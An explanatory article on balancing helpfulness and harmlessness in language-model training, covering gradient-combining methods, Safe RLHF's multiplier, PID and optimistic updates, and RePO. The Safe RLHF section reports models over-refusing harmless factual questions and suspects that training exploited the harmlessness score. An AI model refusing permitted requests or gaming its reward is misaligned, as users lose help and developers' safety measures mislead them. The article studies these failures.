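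Vári-Kakas and colleagues found less benefit from rescaling to length one (p = 1). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how much more often the model's responses won than lost against the best responses in the dataset. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the rescaled method did slightly worse than equal weights on all four objectives: instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Its margin on truthfulness was 11.0 points, compared with 11.9 for equal weights and 11.3 for the starting model. The 0.3-point drop from the starting model could easily be chance, but it illustrates why a method's effects need to be measured even when it comes with a guarantee.

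### Conditions on the guarantee

If no step made any objective worse, no objective could finish below its starting value. But that premise holds only under conditions that language-model training rarely meets.

First, the calculation protects only the objectives included in it. Suppose nobody measures honesty, and its gradient is (0, −1). The MGDA step (0.099, 0.990) then lowers honesty by 0.99, as much as it raises each of the two measured objectives. Similarly, when a reward measures an objective badly, the step protects the score but not the quality it should represent.

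The gradients also have to be accurate, but training estimates them from small batches of prompts and responses. MGDA gives the most weight to short gradients, whose direction is the easiest for random noise to change. Some methods approximate further to save memory. GAPO, for example, calculates its weights from only the last layer of the network, so the objectives may still conflict in the other layers.

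Even with exact gradients, the optimiser may not follow the chosen direction. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. It would therefore turn the toy model's step of (−0.1, 0.3), which harms neither objective, into a multiple of (−1, 1). A step of (−1, 1) would raise harmlessness by 1 unit but lower helpfulness by 1 unit (−2 + 1 = −1), a decline that MGDA had avoided.

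The guarantee applies only to small steps. For example, if a step of size t changes an objective by t − t², the objective improves when t is below 1 but gets worse when t is above 1.

### PCGrad and conflict-averse gradients

PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, changes the gradients instead of searching for weights. As *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes, it compares the gradients in pairs. When two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

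g_i becomes g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

The method then combines the resulting gradients. With two objectives, neither can get worse to first order, but when there are three or more, removing one conflict can create another.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) chooses the step with the best result for the worst-off objective among those within a distance of c × ‖g_0‖ from the average gradient, g_0. The developer sets c between 0 and 1. This limit keeps the step close to the one that improves the average fastest, but if c is small, an objective can still get worse, as the toy model shows.

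| Rule | Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | (−0.1, 0.3) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| PCGrad, averaged | (−0.1, 0.7) | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (0.22, 0.5) | +0.93 | −0.22 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (−0.07, 0.5) | +0.37 | +0.07 |

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* adapts CAGrad to preference data in a method called RACO, which calculates a DPO loss for each objective. RACO replaces CAGrad's average gradient with one that uses the developer's weights, and it caps each objective's weight in the correction at the developer's weight for that objective. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and CAGrad's correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO keeps the 0.3 but lowers the 0.7 to 0.2. The cap stops the correction from overriding the developer's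 choice, but it also weakens the protection of the objective with the smaller weight.

The proof for RACO shows that it approaches points that are both Pareto stationary and stationary for the fixed weighted sum of the losses. Like Pareto optimality, stationarity doesn't rule out a decline on an individual objective. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while the experiments estimated them from small batches.

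In the safety experiments, the team trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. RACO generally improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and on two of the models it was the only method that did so consistently without sacrificing one for the other. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, however, models trained with RACO scored slightly lower on harmlessness than those trained with competing methods, but much higher on helpfulness. The other methods had made the models more harmless by making them much less helpful.

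GPT-5.1 also judged the responses and was told to consider both qualities but put harmlessness first. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, RACO won only 47.6% and 45.8% of comparisons with the two competing methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8 on the base Gemma model, it won 70.5% and 76.5%. These win rates combine the objectives and compare RACO with other trained models, so they can't show whether either objective fell below its starting level.

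### PAMA: a cheaper minimum-norm rule

MGDA needs a separate gradient for every objective, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this cost with a method called PAMA, which works with *advantages* instead. A response's advantage on an objective is how much better it scored than a baseline. PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero, then finds the weighted average closest to zero. For a set of non-negative numbers, this is simply the smallest one:

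- advantages of 2, 1 and 0.5 give a combined advantage of 0.5
- advantages of 2, 1 and −0.5 become 2, 1 and 0, and give a combined advantage of 0

When applied to each response separately, the rule reinforces only responses that beat the baseline on every objective. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, assuming smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate. But a combined advantage of zero also counts as convergence, so the proof does not rule out a model that has learned very little.

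PAMA did well on an easy pair of objectives in its developers' own tests. They trained GPT-2, a model with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were positive and long. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, against 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. The results were more mixed for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to give harmless and long answers.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length | Sum |
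|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB (an approximation of MGDA) | −0.28 | 9.08 | 8.80 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 | 5.22 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 | 3.58 |

He and Maghsudi describe this as a favourable trade-off, yet PAMA had the lowest length score of the three. Ranking the methods by the sum would exactly reverse their order on harmlessness. The Llama results come from a single random seed, and without the starting model's scores they can't show whether any objective declined.

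### PAMA on maths problems

Lu and colleagues gave PAMA a harder test by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy required an exact match with the correct answer, conciseness depended on how a response's length compared with the average of earlier responses, and clarity required explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". The table shows results under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt. Each of the two learning-rate schedules had its own set of runs.

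| Learning rate | Weighting | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | PAMA | 0.360 | 1,936 | 0.385 |
| Constant | Equal, fixed | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| Constant | Equal, hypervolume-guided | 0.825 | 683 | 0.955 |
| Falling | PAMA | 0.360 | 1,934 | 0.387 |
| Falling | Equal, fixed | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Falling | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

PAMA did far worse than equal weights on all three objectives. Its accuracy was also between 0.34 and 0.38 under two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The average response was close to the limit of 2,048 tokens, so the model may often have reached it before giving an answer.

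PAMA's formula suggests an explanation. If all eight sampled responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, every accuracy advantage is zero and the combined advantage is zero too, so the model learns nothing from that prompt about conciseness or clarity. With three yes-or-no rewards, this can happen often. This would be the same stall as in the MGDA example, a failure to learn rather than a hidden decline.

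He and Maghsudi had not released their code, so Lu and colleagues wrote their own version from the published method and settings. A mistake in that version, or settings unsuited to the new task, could also explain the result. In later experiments, Lu and Jiang found that PAMA also failed to learn on two smaller Qwen models, but both had worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent check.

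### Lu and colleagues' two weighting rules

The *hypervolume-guided* rule keeps weights chosen by a person and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor depends on the *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the best versions of the model cover. With two objectives it is an area. Suppose that the best version so far scores 0.8 and 0.5, which covers an area of 0.40. A new version that scores 0.9 and 0.3 adds a strip of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the factor rises from 0.5 to

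0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(0.03) = 0.545

The rule thus strengthens the training signal even though the second score has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. Under GRPO, the factor may have little effect, because it is the same for every response in a training step and standard GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which cancels a common factor. The small differences between the equal-weight runs with and without the factor could be due to chance.

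A different way to calculate hypervolume can expose declines. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, multiplies together the improvements over the starting model on four objectives. A model trained only to render legible text scored zero because its images had become slightly less attractive than the starting model's. The product still hides differences between models that improved on all four objectives. The paper's method scored 4.49 against 0.41 for fixed weights, although its text accuracy was lower (0.83 against 0.88).

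Lu and colleagues' *gradient-based* rule changes the weights themselves. For each objective, it calculates

I_i = g_i · (g_1 + … + g_m)

then multiplies the weight by exp(ηI_i/μ), where η and μ control the speed of change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or points the same way as the others. I_i is also the first-order change in objective i from an equal-weight step. In the toy model it is 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. The rule would therefore take weight away from harmlessness because an equal-weight step makes it worse, whereas MGDA would give it 70% of the weight.

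On the maths problems, this did no visible harm. The weight on conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which is harder to learn. Responses were still shorter than with equal fixed weights (650 tokens against 861), and accuracy and clarity were slightly higher. However, response length with equal fixed weights depended heavily on the learning-rate schedule, and was 687 tokens with a constant rate.

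Lu and colleagues warn that better averages don't guarantee Pareto optimality. Each figure in the table is an average over several non-dominated versions of the model saved during training, so no single version necessarily has all three average scores. Lu and colleagues therefore also plotted the versions individually. Neither rule helped much with Ministral-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy.

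Lu and Jiang then compared nine balancing methods, including MGDA and GradNorm. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, all except PAMA improved conciseness and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this happened only with fixed weights. Accuracy sometimes fell even when the objectives' gradients did not strongly conflict, so correcting gradient conflicts would not have been enough. Their method, COVER, instead raises an objective's weight when high-scoring responses stop being better on that objective. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER reached a final accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.358 for fixed weights, but this was still 0.101 below its peak.

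## Safe RLHF: a safety weight that adjusts itself

The gradient-combining methods try to raise both helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Safe RLHF instead maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. It enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ, which sets the weight on harm. Dai and colleagues took the idea from safe reinforcement learning, a field that trains robots and other agents to earn rewards while limiting hazards. They believe they were the first to combine it with RLHF.

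### Separate labels and a cost with a fixed zero

Crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

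Besides the harmlessness rankings, the cost model learns from the safe or unsafe labels. To use the labels, Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, and give it a cost of zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(response is harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−cost)

If the cost model is right, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance. Costs, unlike rewards, have a fixed zero, so a developer can state a limit on them.

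The rankings matter as well as the labels. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost with the output of a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less. They think the rankings provide the direction in which to change the model, and the labels indicate whether it has changed enough.

### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

Ideally, the model would earn the highest possible reward while every response to every prompt had a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, because a language model gives some probability to a vast number of responses and training samples only a few of them. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

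J_C = average cost + d, which must be at most 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Safe RLHF used d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the next two, so the average cost had to be at most 0 and then at most −3. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF turns the problem into a contest between the model and the multiplier:

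minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ × J_C

J_R is the average reward. If J_C is positive, a larger λ increases the expression, so λ grows and the model has more reason to reduce harm. If J_C is negative, λ shrinks and the model can concentrate on reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts the size of each update, adjusts the model to raise (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ). The update also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a loss for imitating ordinary instruction data.
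3. The program adds the new costs to a moving average, which serves as the estimate of J_C.
4. It updates the multiplier with ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α × λ(k) × J_C, where α is the multiplier's learning rate.

The limit protects a fixed level of safety, regardless of how safe the starting model was. Suppose a starting model has an average cost of −5 and the limit is 0. The constraint is met from the start, so λ shrinks, and the model can gain reward by becoming more harmful until its average cost is close to 0. This decline is hidden because the constraint remains satisfied throughout. The risk grows when developers repeat the training, because each round starts from a model that the previous round made safer. Tightening the limit to −3 left less room for this decline. A developer could remove that room by setting the limit to the starting model's own average cost.

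### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model with hostile prompts (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Each round also used new preference data, a new reward model and a new cost model.

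On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. GPT-4 and human evaluators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The last column gives the share of comparisons that Beaver-v3 would be expected to win against Alpaca-7B on the standard Elo scale.

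| Quality | Evaluator | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Humans | +364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | +238 | 80% |

The model improved on both objectives compared with the starting model, so these measurements show no hidden decline. However, two of the three sources of evaluation prompts focused on safety, with prompts written for the 14 harm categories or taken from red-teaming. A model can improve on such prompts and still become too cautious with ordinary ones.

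Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found signs of this when they ran Safe RLHF on newer models as a comparison for their own method. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 0.94 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 5.04. But when they asked each method's model 817 harmless factual questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), Safe RLHF averaged 0.212, the highest of the five methods. Human judges preferred its responses in 31.8% of comparisons on helpfulness, the lowest rate of the four methods they ranked, but in 55.0% on harmlessness, the second highest.

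Liang and colleagues suspect that training exploited the harmlessness score. The multiplier is probably not the main cause, since Reward Soup, which trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters, scored almost as high on refusals (0.189) without a multiplier. The refusal scores also don't establish a decline, because there is no score for the starting model to compare them with. Measuring refusals of harmless questions before and after training would show whether there was a decline.

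### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight ν on cost, using reward − ν × cost as the total. They tried seven values of ν and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B.

| Fixed weight ν | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Both improved, but less than with Safe RLHF |
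| 5, 10 and 100 | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |

The useful weights evidently lie between 0.5 and 5, and the team tried only two values in that range. A finer search might have narrowed the gap, as it might have in Kendall and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty weighting with searched weights. The multiplier's practical advantage is that it finds a weight in one run, whereas the search took seven.

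The fixed-weight formula also lacks Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ. With ν = 100, the cost term is a hundred times its usual size and dominates the total, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model has relatively little effect. This difference in scale could cause part of the damage at large weights.

### How fast the multiplier recovers

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the traditional rule for updating a multiplier:

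λ(k+1) = λ(k) + α × J_C, or 0 if the result is negative

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ instead, which keeps λ positive without a special case for zero. The extra factor of λ in its formula comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ × J_C with respect to ln λ is λ × J_C. Because of this factor, λ changes slowly when it is small, even if the model is far over the limit.

Suppose J_C stays at 3 and α is 0.04, the value Dai and colleagues used in the second and third rounds. Under the limit used in those rounds, J_C = 3 means the average cost is 0, so the average response is on the boundary between safe and harmful. The published rule multiplies λ by e^(0.12λ) at each update, which lowers 1/λ by about 0.12. For λ to rise from 0.01 to 1, 1/λ has to fall from 100 to 1, which takes about 99/0.12 = 825 updates. The additive rule adds 0.12 to λ at each update, so the same rise takes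 about eight.

| Starting λ | Weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ) | Updates to reach λ = 1, Safe RLHF rule | Updates, additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 75 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 825 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 8,325 | 8 |

These figures are calculations from the published formula, not an observed failure. They assume that J_C stays constant, but in practice it would change as the model learned. The formula also makes λ shrink slowly. With J_C at −3, λ takes about eight updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 but more than 800 to reach 0.01. The average cost would therefore have to stay well below the limit for a long time before λ became so small. That could happen in a later round that starts from a safe model, and a new batch of red-teaming prompts might then push the average cost over the limit while λ was still tiny.

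A developer who tracked the average cost would see the violation, but one who tracked only the combined score, (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ), might miss it. At λ = 0.01, cost has a weight of about 1% in that score, so if reward rose by 1 and cost rose by 5, the score would still rise by about 0.94.

Large multipliers have the opposite problem: they change too quickly. Starting from λ = 1 with J_C fixed at 3, the published rule raises λ past 100 in ten updates, which raises the weight on cost from 50% to 99%. If J_C then changed to −3, a single update would multiply λ by e^−12, cutting it from 100 to about 0.0006. Even with J_C back at 3, returning to λ = 1 would take more than 13,000 updates. Such an abrupt reversal is unlikely, partly because Safe RLHF smooths its estimate of J_C, but the example shows how strongly the speed of adjustment depends on the current value of λ.

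### Smoothing, division and caps

*The moving average* stops λ from reacting to every unusual batch of prompts, but it also delays the response to real changes. For example, if λ depends on a simple average over the last ten batches and the model's true J_C jumps from −1 to 1, the average takes five new batches to reach 0. Until then, the constraint appears satisfied and λ keeps shrinking, although the current model breaks the limit. The average combines results from several recent versions of the model, so it may not describe the one the developer releases.

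*Dividing by 1 + λ* limits the size of the updates. Stooke and colleagues adopted it because a large multiplier could otherwise change the model so much in one step that training became unstable. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on another constrained method, points out that the division changes the length of the combined gradient but not its direction. The weights on reward and cost become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). These always add up to one, so more weight on harm means less on helpfulness, and at λ = 100 the reward's weight is only about 1%. Because the weights still change with λ, developers can't directly compare totals from different steps.

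*A cap on λ* would have to come from the code that implements the update, because the published formula has no upper limit. With a cap of 10, for example, the weight on cost could never exceed 91%, so helpfulness would always keep some influence. The cap would also make sudden falls in λ smaller, since one update at J_C = −3 would take λ from 10 to 3 rather than from 100 to 0.0006. However, if training could not produce a model that met the cost limit, λ would stay at the cap and the violation would continue. A cap also wouldn't help if λ were stuck near zero. Fixing that would require a lower limit on λ or the additive rule.

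### Oscillation, and a limit met only on average

The multiplier λ accumulates past violations, so it reacts late. It grows for as long as the average cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit and pushes the cost well below it. λ then shrinks until the model, now training mostly for reward, breaks the limit again. Stooke and colleagues observed such swings, or a large overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. According to its documentation, OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, adds a further delay in its *Lagrangian Methods* by updating λ only after a whole round of updates to the agent.

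An example with two possible models shows why this matters for the version the developer keeps. Model A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while model B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The average cost must be at most 0. Reward − λ × cost is 1 − λ for A and λ for B, so A is better when λ is below 0.5 and B is better when it is above. Suppose training always finds the better model, and λ starts at 0.4 and follows the additive rule with a learning rate of 0.2.

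| Update | λ | Better model | Reward | Cost | Combined score | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | B | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | B | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Averaged over all of training, the cost is 0 and the reward is 0.5, which is the best result possible within the limit. But no single version of the model achieves it. If the developer stops after an odd number of updates, the saved model is A, which breaks the limit, and after an even number it is B, which is safe but useless. The moving average of the cost is 0 over any even number of updates, and the combined score is 0.6 at every step, so the developer can't tell from either which model was saved. If the starting model had a cost of 0, saving A would be a hidden decline in harmlessness. To detect it, the developer would have to score the saved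 model by itself on new prompts.

A smaller learning rate would bring λ closer to 0.5, but λ would still cross that value repeatedly, so the better model would keep switching between A and B. The ideal solution is a model that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half. But at λ = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them have the same combined score, so nothing steers training towards the even mixture. Real language models change gradually, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages extreme behaviour, so the swings should be less abrupt than in the example.

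An *average-iterate* guarantee covers the average of all the versions of a model produced during training, while a *last-iterate* guarantee covers the final one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods like Safe RLHF have no last-iterate guarantee, even under favourable mathematical conditions. A given run can still succeed without one. Beaver-v3 was a single saved model, and its responses were much less harmful than Alpaca-7B's in evaluations.

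### PID control

Engineers have long dealt with similar delays in thermostats and other controllers. Stooke and colleagues recognised the traditional multiplier rule as *integral* control, which reacts to the sum of past errors. They added a *proportional* term, which reacts to the current error, and a *derivative* term, which reacts to its growth. The result is called PID control:

λ = K_P × (current violation) + K_I × (sum of violations) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

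The sum and λ can't fall below zero, and the derivative term ignores decreases in cost. The developer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The table applies the rule to a fixed series of violations, with K_I = 0.1 and the other gains set to 0 or 0.2. The violation before the first update is 0.

| Update | Violation | Integral only | With proportional term | With all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
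| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The violation is largest at the second update. Under integral control, λ peaks two updates later and is still 0.7 when the model is well within the limit. With all three terms, λ peaks at the same update as the violation and then falls faster.

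Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In one of the harder tasks, with a four-legged robot, integral control produced large swings in cost, and the proportional term removed most of them without much loss of reward. Raising K_I also suppressed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

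The team measured safety during training by adding up only the violations, so a period well below the limit could not offset one above it. In the example with models A and B, this total would grow by 1 every second update, while the average cost stayed at 0. The total is a better warning of oscillation than the average, but it still describes the whole run, not the final model.

They also found that the right multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. If A's reward were 10 instead of 1, λ would have to reach 5 before B became the better choice. Reward models in RLHF have no natural unit, so a learning rate that works with one may be too slow for another. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then went almost the same way even when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

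Later papers on robots and other simulated agents agree that PID control reduces oscillation, but not that it solves the problem. According to *CSPO*, PID control replaces one difficulty with another because it adds settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tried several sets of PID gains on a task with multiple constraints, and only a narrow range kept the costs steadily near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised challenge even with a single multiplier.

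Two recent proposals change the rule further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and it shows that the traditional and PID rules have the form of special cases of its own rule. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the tendency of multipliers to jump between extremes. For a fixed model, λ × J_C is a straight line in λ, so its maximum is at zero if the model meets the limit and at the largest allowed λ if it doesn't. Their method changes the objective so that the maximum can lie in between. It kept average cost within the limit in all six settings they tested.

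### Updating the multiplier after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem. Its example is an agent that moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can solve the task by choosing at random between the two moves available at each point, which puts it in each place a third of the time. But no fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably leads training to that solution, and adjusting the weights during training doesn't settle on it either.

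They proved that the changing sequence of models nevertheless meets the limits in the long run, provided that λ keeps changing. The proof assumes that some model can meet every limit with room to spare, that the rewards are bounded, and that the estimates of average reward are unbiased. The long-run reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the multiplier's learning rate and B is a bound on how far any reward can be from its required level. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.005. The guarantee does not cover any single model taken from the sequence.

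Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the agent λ as an extra input and train it to act well for many values of λ. After training, the agent's parameters stay fixed, but a program keeps measuring the rewards and updating λ, which changes how the agent behaves.

The method suits a robot that has to divide its time between places, but it would be awkward for a chatbot. In the two-model example, the deployed system would alternate between A and B, so the average cost would meet the limit while half of the users received responses from the harmful model. The developer would also need a reliable harm score for live conversations, since the system would keep adjusting its behaviour based on that score.

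### The optimistic method and its guarantee

Li, Ju and Shroff aimed for a guarantee that covers the final model. They illustrated the problem with a simple contest in which one side adjusts x to raise x × y and the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update moves the pair part of the way around the solution and slightly outwards, multiplying its distance from the solution by √1.01. After 500 updates, the pair is about 12 times as far away as it started.

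Their remedy, the *optimistic primal-dual* method, makes each side respond to a prediction of the other's next move. For the multiplier, this means replacing the current violation g(t) with

2 × g(t) − g(t−1)

The correction adds the latest change in the violation, g(t) − g(t−1), to the current violation. If the violation falls from 3 to 2 to 1, the last two corrected values are 1 and 0. The multiplier stops growing before the model reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot. The correction is closely related to PID control. The sum of all the changes is the current violation, so under the additive rule, and ignoring the floor at zero, the correction is the same as integral and proportional control with equal gains.

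A model with only two possible responses illustrates the difference. The first response has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so it is the best solution and perfect training would leave it unchanged. The standard method, with large steps, kept oscillating, while the optimistic method converged to the solution.

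The theorem states that the distance between the final model and the best one shrinks by at least a constant factor at each update, so the final version can be made as good as desired. It depends on several assumptions:

- Some model meets every limit with room to spare.
- All the rewards and costs stay within a fixed range.
- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.
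- The step sizes are suitable for the range of the rewards and the number of constraints.
- Each update finds the exact best adjustment among all possible probability distributions over responses.

The last assumption fails for real language models, which can only adjust their parameters using estimates from sampled responses. For these models, Li, Ju and Shroff prove a weaker result. It also requires that small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the response probabilities, and that the error in each update is bounded. The final model then ends up in a neighbourhood of the best one and may still break the limit slightly. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the update errors and on the minimum response probability, which can be extremely small. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−60.

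They then compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both reward and safety in the final evaluation, while the standard version became less safe by the end of training. However, the team deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable. They set the multiplier's learning rate to 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs, and the language model's learning rate to about five times the original. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates aggressive settings better, but not that the original runs oscillated. The evaluation also used the same reward and cost models as training, so it could not detect harm that the cost model missed.

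## Average harm limits that leave unsafe responses in place

Even if λ settles and the final model meets the limit on average harm, it may still give many harmful answers, because very safe responses offset the unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

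In their example, the model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. By the cost model's formula, however, a response with a cost of 5 has a 99% chance of being harmful. About half of the model's responses are therefore harmful, whereas a single response with a cost of −2.5 would have only an 8% chance of being harmful.

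A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help. Under the limit of −3 used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the model could comply by lowering the first cost from −10 to −11 and leaving the harmful response unchanged. A one-point reduction in any response's cost lowers the average by the same amount, and it may be easier to make an existing refusal firmer than to train the model to refuse where it currently gives a harmful response.

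Safety compensation can hide a decline in safety, although the unsafe responses may have been there before training. Suppose the starting model answers four prompts with a cost of −1 each, and the tuned model answers them with costs of −10, 2, 2 and 2. The average is −1 in both cases, but three of the four responses have become unsafe. Counting the responses with positive costs would reveal the change.

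The average limit is still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard form of constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among the responses of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Part of its appeal is that the average cost is a linear function of the response probabilities, which lets the second paper reduce the problem to a search for one number, λ.

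### Training a model that already meets the limit

To test whether Safe RLHF would remove unsafe responses that the average concealed, Peng and colleagues selected three sets of training prompts. Before training, Alpaca-7B's average cost was above the limit on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third, even though nearly half of its responses on the third set were unsafe. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

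Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on the third set, as expected from the multiplier rule when the limit is already met. Peng and colleagues also report that about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF training. With their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), only a few were unsafe.

### How RePO penalises each unsafe response

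RePO replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

maximise: average reward − λ × average of max(0, cost) − β × D_KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

A safe response adds nothing to the penalty, however negative its cost, so it can't offset an unsafe one. The weight λ follows the rule

λ(k+1) = λ(k) + α × average of max(0, cost), up to a fixed maximum

In the two-prompt example, the average of max(0, cost) is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. With α = 0.1, the value Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca-7B, λ rises by 0.25 at each update. The traditional multiplier rule would lower λ by 0.25, because the plain average is −2.5. Under RePO, λ never falls because the added term is never negative.

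PPO uses advantages, which compare each response with a baseline, so an unsafe response with a cost of 5 counts as an improvement if the baseline is 8. RePO therefore uses the original costs to separate safe responses from unsafe ones in each batch. It trains the model on reward alone for safe responses and on (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ), the same combination as in Safe RLHF, for unsafe ones.

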